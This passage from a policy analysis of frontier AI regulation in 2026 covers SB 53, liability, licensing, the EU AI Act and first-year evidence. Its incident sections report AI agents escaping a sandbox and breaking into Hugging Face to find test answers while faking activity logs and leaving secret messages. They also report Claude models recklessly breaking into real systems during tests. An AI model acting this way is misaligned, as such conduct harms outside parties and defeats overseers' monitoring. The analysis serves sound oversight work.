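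The first, the Assure Act, would place third-party auditors in major AI companies. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that it would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. The bill would let state officials stop a company from training a model in an emergency, according to *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. ARI had listed the lack of emergency powers among SB 53's main faults.

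State senator Josh Becker introduced the second, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with the state attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a sponsor. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving companies, which Becker did not name. It would limit the share of computing power they could devote to AI that builds more capable successors, and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. The companies would also publish monthly reports on how they divide computing power between safety work and making models more capable, and independent evaluators would verify the reports.

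Becker's limits are substantive rules, and verification would enforce them. This would avoid the main weakness of the Illinois audit, because evaluators would check companies against a limit the state had set. But officials would have to choose the right limit and decide which work counts as self-improvement when AI already writes much of these companies' code.

KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package from the same day that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. It is unclear whether the moratorium is a third proposal or a description of Becker's limits.

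The federal government may get auditors into the companies before Illinois does. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, a year before Illinois requires it. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which would settle what the auditors should look for, aren't due until a month later, on January 31, 2027.

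### Making developers pay for harm

Auditors check a company's precautions. Under a liability rule, the state would instead make the company pay for the harm it causes and let it decide which precautions are worth taking.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is the best-known advocate of using liability to govern frontier AI. Courts already apply strict liability to people who blast with dynamite or keep wild animals, because those activities endanger others even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts should treat frontier AI development the same way. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he rejects three other scholars' view that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

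Strict liability works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. In Noema, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the toll was one million or ten million. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, looks to the nuclear power industry for a way to handle disasters that are catastrophic but still insurable, whereas Weil is concerned with those that no insurer could cover.

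*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using punitive damages to charge for a catastrophe before it happens. When a model causes a smaller accident that points to a larger danger, the court would add a sum for the catastrophe that could have happened.

Weil explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* how the sum should behave. Call the expected uninsurable harm *N*, and the total compensation the company can expect to pay for ordinary accidents *C<sub>T</sub>*. A company that reduces *N* should pay less in punitive damages. One that reduces only *C<sub>T</sub>* should not, unless it eliminates compensable accidents altogether. The simplest rule that works this way is:

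punitive damages = *N* × (compensation in this case ÷ *C<sub>T</sub>*)

Over all the accidents that might happen, the expected punitive bill then comes to exactly *N*.

As an illustration, suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, so the expected harm, *N*, is $10 million. A developer with $100 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so ordinary liability gives it reason to spend only up to $100,000 on preventing the catastrophe. If there is also a 10% chance of one lesser accident, and a court would charge the developer $100 million in punitive damages for it, the expected punitive damages are $10 million, equal to *N*.

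The developer would now pay for a $4 million safeguard that halves the catastrophic risk, because the safeguard would reduce its expected punitive damages by $5 million. A safeguard that halved only the chance of the lesser accident would save the developer nothing on expected punitive damages, because the award would double to $200 million.

Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that developers could still escape liability by preventing the lesser accidents, which serve as warning shots, without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore base the award largely on how closely the accident is tied to the catastrophic risk. A model that deceived its operators and stole money might lead to a huge award, while one that gave bad tax advice might lead to none.

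Courts would also struggle to estimate *N*. Juries routinely put a value on injuries, but they have no record of AI catastrophes to work from, and a tenfold error in the probability makes the award ten times too high or too low. A rough estimate may still be better than the present system, which charges developers almost nothing for the risk of harms too large to compensate. The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. If the lesser accident in the example did $1 million of damage, the punitive award would be 100 times the compensation.

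By February 2026 Weil had added insurance requirements that would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's notice of a talk he gave that month. Insurers would then have their own reason to inspect developers before anything went wrong.

Ball would use liability in nearly the opposite way. He proposed an earlier version of his June 2026 safe harbor in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025). Developers could voluntarily seek certification from a private standards body, and those that earned it would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

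Ball and Weil both co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, along with many others, and neither wants legislators to write technical rules. They disagree about what a company should owe when its model does harm even though the company was careful. Weil would make the company pay in full, so it would always have a reason to look for safeguards beyond those in any standard. Ball would protect a company that met the standard, so it would know its obligations in advance but gain less from exceeding them, and victims would bear more of the loss.

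Ball's bargain depends on the quality of the standards, and a legislature might require very little. A February 2026 bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect a developer from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol. Nobody would have to audit the protocol or set a minimum standard for it. A company could therefore write a weak protocol, follow it, and gain immunity from negligence claims over such harms.

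### Permission before training or release

Auditors usually look at what a company has already done, and courts award damages after someone is hurt. The main argument for licensing is that neither audits nor liability is much use against a disaster that nobody can reverse or pay for.

Anthropic chose to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities, but ARI's *After Mythos* argues that little in current law would reliably make the next developer do the same. ARI wants independent experts to examine dangerous models before release, using safety cases like the ones Ball and Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish. Companies in aviation and energy already have to make such cases.

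A license to release a model would come too late for some dangers. Someone could steal the model during development, or the company could lose control of it while using it internally. A license to train would cover those dangers, but officials would have to decide before there was a model to test, so they could judge only the developer's security, plans and record.

Illinois already has a very weak permission requirement. From January 2027, large developers may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, according to Morrison Foerster. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, but not whether the model is safe.

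Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill goes beyond licensing, because a company could not get permission for a banned system, however good its safety case. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

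Ball objects that licensing officials have no criteria for saying yes, so they default to refusal. Officials do have an incentive to refuse, because they will take the blame if a model they approve later causes a disaster, while few people will notice the benefits lost when they refuse a safe one. Congress could reduce the problem by publishing criteria and setting a deadline after which a company may go ahead, as OpenAI proposed for federal evaluations. But an understaffed agency would then let dangerous models through by missing its deadlines. Licensing therefore needs a competent agency more than any other remedy does, and the federal government had not built one by the end of 2026.

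A license binds only the companies that have to apply for it. ARI acknowledges that dangerous capabilities also spread through published research, openly released models, and unauthorized copying by foreign developers who train systems on a leading model's answers.

### How the European Union's law compares

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the European Union's AI Act with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as laws that generally require developers to assess and disclose their risks. The documents are similar, but the AI Act gives the regulator much more power over what happens after disclosure.

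The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, report serious incidents, secure it against attack, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. SB 53, by contrast, only requires a company to carry out the mitigations it has promised. Developers in Europe also propose their own safety measures, but the European Commission can find them inadequate.

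The Commission can also demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model, including by accessing the source code. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking SB 53, but the law gives no official the power to test a model or take it off the market.

Developers' duties under these European rules began on August 2, 2025. Under the original act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine developers on August 2, 2026, and models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

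The maximum fine is much higher in Europe than in California. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, November 2026), or about $1 million every eight minutes. The European maximum is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $17 billion in revenue every quarter for a year, that would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

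## What the first year of evidence shows

As far as the public record shows, no company paid a penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. This may be because every company complied, or because the state could not tell whether they had. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

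### Checking a company against its own plan

The first public accusation came about five weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

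OpenAI answered that a model needed those safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. It had no definitive test for such independence, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

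The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it had announced no finding by early December 2026.

Outsiders could make this accusation only because OpenAI had published both documents, and SB 53 turned a broken promise into a possible violation. That counts in favor of disclosure. But outsiders could not settle the dispute. An auditor with access to the test results could have judged how independently the model worked, but not what an unclear framework meant. Preventing that ambiguity would require someone to make companies write precise frameworks, and no official in California has that power.

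SB 53 allows companies to weaken their plans, and scorecards help outsiders notice when they do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, scores nine leading companies twice a year. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the institute's mid-2026 finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points.

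The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a team led by Stanford researchers, covers disclosure more broadly. The team scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including what they reveal about training data, computing power and the effects of their models. The average fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The scores date from December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so they reflect voluntary transparency rather than the law's effects. Many of the indicators also cover matters that SB 53 does not address.

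### What METR found at Anthropic

Scorecards measure what companies publish, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has compared Anthropic's public statements with its private data. Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

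In its next report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Doubling is a threshold in Anthropic's own policy. The company crosses it when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

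Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which, according to Brinsa, gave a central estimate of just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said the company might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

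SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a prosecutor would struggle to use that ban here. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, and the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. But a reader of the public report would have thought the company was further from its threshold than the company did.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Neither 1.3 times nor three times would have surprised them. Anthropic had given the team scores for unreleased models, internal metrics on training and interviews with staff. But it redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying the details could help other developers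 speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

This is good evidence for verification, since METR found a difference that no reader of the public report could have seen. It also shows the limits of voluntary verification, because Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data and could have vetoed publication of another review of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says, however, that Anthropic redacted nothing.

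Anthropic also missed a gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. It disclosed in the August report that the gap had lasted eleven months, according to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A disclosure law cannot make a company report a fault it has not noticed, but an outside tester might find one.

### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach

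In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only internet access was through an internal service that downloaded software. The models, working as autonomous agents, found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They had reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, so they broke into it using stolen credentials and other methods.

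Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already tested the breach against the law's definition of a critical safety incident, and found the answer uncertain. With what outsiders have learned since, the definition applies roughly as follows:

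| What SB 53 makes reportable | Does the breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury | No: no reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes | No: far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model, resulting in death or injury | No: OpenAI arguably lost control, but there were no reported injuries |
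| Deception by a model, if all three of these hold: | |
| (a) the model deceives its developer to get past controls or monitoring | Probably |
| (b) this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior | Probably |
| (c) it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful |

Arnold and Llerena were unsure about (a) in July because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had done so by faking parts of their activity logs and leaving one another secret messages on a message board. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack.

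On (b), the law excludes only tests designed to produce the deceptive behavior, and OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking skill. KQED reported that the law excludes this kind of evaluation, but the exclusion in the text is narrower than that.

That leaves (c), which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial damage and came nowhere near causing mass casualties. One could still argue that it satisfies (c), because SB 53 counts autonomous cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and these agents did both. Hundreds of agents that cooperate and falsify their logs also make a billion-dollar attack easier to imagine. California's answer is therefore defensible but not obviously right, and Snow gave it before METR and Redwood published their findings.

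A threshold like this partly defeats the purpose of incident reports, which is to help officials decide when to investigate, because officials often need an investigation to establish whether a model deceived anyone or raised the risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped, but New York's new office could ask for more through its rules.

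The state might not have learned much from a report anyway. Arnold and Llerena note that the existing laws require little more than a date and a short summary. The public would not have seen the report, and CalMatters (2025) points out that even legislators may get a redacted version. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold to Mission Local, saying the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable for ordinary data breaches, but this was the first known case of unreleased models attacking another company on their own, and few events short of a disaster seem more important to report to a safety regulator.

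### Would SB 1047 have done better?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. He is probably right about the reporting duty. The bill would have required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Reportable incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls, neither of which required deception or an injury. OpenAI could still have argued that the breach did not demonstrably increase the risk of such a harm.

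It is harder to show that SB 1047 would have prevented the breach. Calvin argued that mandatory audits and a duty to take extra precautions could have stopped such incidents. An auditor would probably not have found a software flaw that nobody knew about. But OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May, and an auditor might have asked why the tests continued.

Wiener had an interest in the answer because he was running for Congress partly on AI safety. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong but didn't consider the work finished.

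### What companies disclosed without being compelled

People who think disclosure is enough can point out that the public learned a great deal about the summer's incidents even though SB 53 didn't require companies to disclose any of it. The day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI later paused some work on an upcoming model, Astra, until it had better security.

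Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment, so these incidents would not meet even part (a) of California's test. Meta also disclosed a breakout. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of the three companies' incidents triggered the law.

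Voluntary disclosure had limits, though. Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI came forward. In September Reuters connected OpenAI to an undisclosed incident from May, in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate the Hugging Face breach, but only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. Both groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded, so the public got a detailed account of the models' actions but very little about the company's.

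Other laws fill only part of the gap. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if it matters to investors, and that every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. But a company that discovers alarming behavior in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI (Alabama Attorney General, 2026), but both were reacting to what they had learned from the companies or the press.

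In August OpenAI itself said that reporting was not enough. It asked California to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). These substantive rules could also hold back competitors, since OpenAI said its own new safeguards had come at "great cost", which smaller companies might be unable to bear. That is a reason to examine the proposal's details, but it does not make the breach less serious.

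### Whether insiders can speak

If companies control what outsiders see, employees are the main check on them. Critics of SB 53's whistleblower rules object most that the rules cover too few people. The engineers who ran OpenAI's internal network might have been the first to notice agents moving through it, but SB 53's special protection does not cover engineers outside safety roles. Late amendments narrowed the covered group, and KQED attributes the softening of the whole bill to industry resistance.

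An OpenAI safety researcher who did qualify would have faced a second problem, because under the state's interpretation OpenAI had no duty to report the breach, so hiding it would not have violated the reporting rule. A warning about the danger itself would have had to meet the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk.

California's general whistleblower law might have worked better. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Under the California law, any employee who reasonably believed that OpenAI had violated the Act could have reported it. But the crime requires intent, and nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The federal whistleblower bill would avoid much of this difficulty because it covers every worker and sets no minimum number of casualties.

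In the best-known dismissal of the year, the Wall Street Journal reported in February, OpenAI fired its vice president of product policy in January 2026. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she called absolutely false, and said her departure had nothing to do with any concern she had raised. The case does not test these rules, because outsiders cannot tell which account is right and, even if she was fired for objecting, SB 53 would probably not have protected her. Sexual content in a chatbot is not a catastrophic risk under the law.

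Some insiders speak publicly. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, and Mission Local reported that an Anthropic researcher had quit over safety. But people can sign a letter or resign without disclosing confidential information, which is what whistleblower protections are for. No use of SB 53's new channels has become public, but this is weak evidence that employees aren't using them, since the reports are confidential and the attorney general does not have to publish anonymized figures until 2027.

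### What the public wants

Polls show that most Americans want more regulation of AI, but they don't show which kind people want. In a survey published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent said not far enough, and 21% said too far.

Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults that spring with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition. When asked to choose, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. About seven in ten also wanted independent experts to test AI systems, which is closer to verification than to disclosure alone.

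The Future of Life Institute, which wants strict limits on AI, polled 2,000 adults in the fall of 2025. Of those, 64% thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or that nobody should do so until it was proven safe and controllable.

None of these polls offered a choice between disclosure and stronger rules. Someone who wanted the government to go further than it had in early 2025 might be satisfied with SB 53, which had not become law when Pew and Gallup ran their polls. The results mainly weigh against the view that even disclosure goes too far.

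### What California has still to work out

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published Singer, Bateman and colleagues' guide to implementing SB 53. They argue that legislators may entrench bad policies if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. They defend SB 53 because a disclosure law should produce the evidence legislators need to decide.

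By that standard the first year was a partial success. Legislators now have much better evidence of the dangers, though most of it came from voluntary disclosures, outside researchers and the press. Singer and colleagues call for stronger outside evaluation and conclude that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also list basic decisions the state should make early, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

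More detailed frameworks might have prevented the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. Better sorting of reports at the Office of Emergency Services would not have helped with Hugging Face, because no company has to send a report in that case. Michael Chen, one of the guide's writers, now works at that office.
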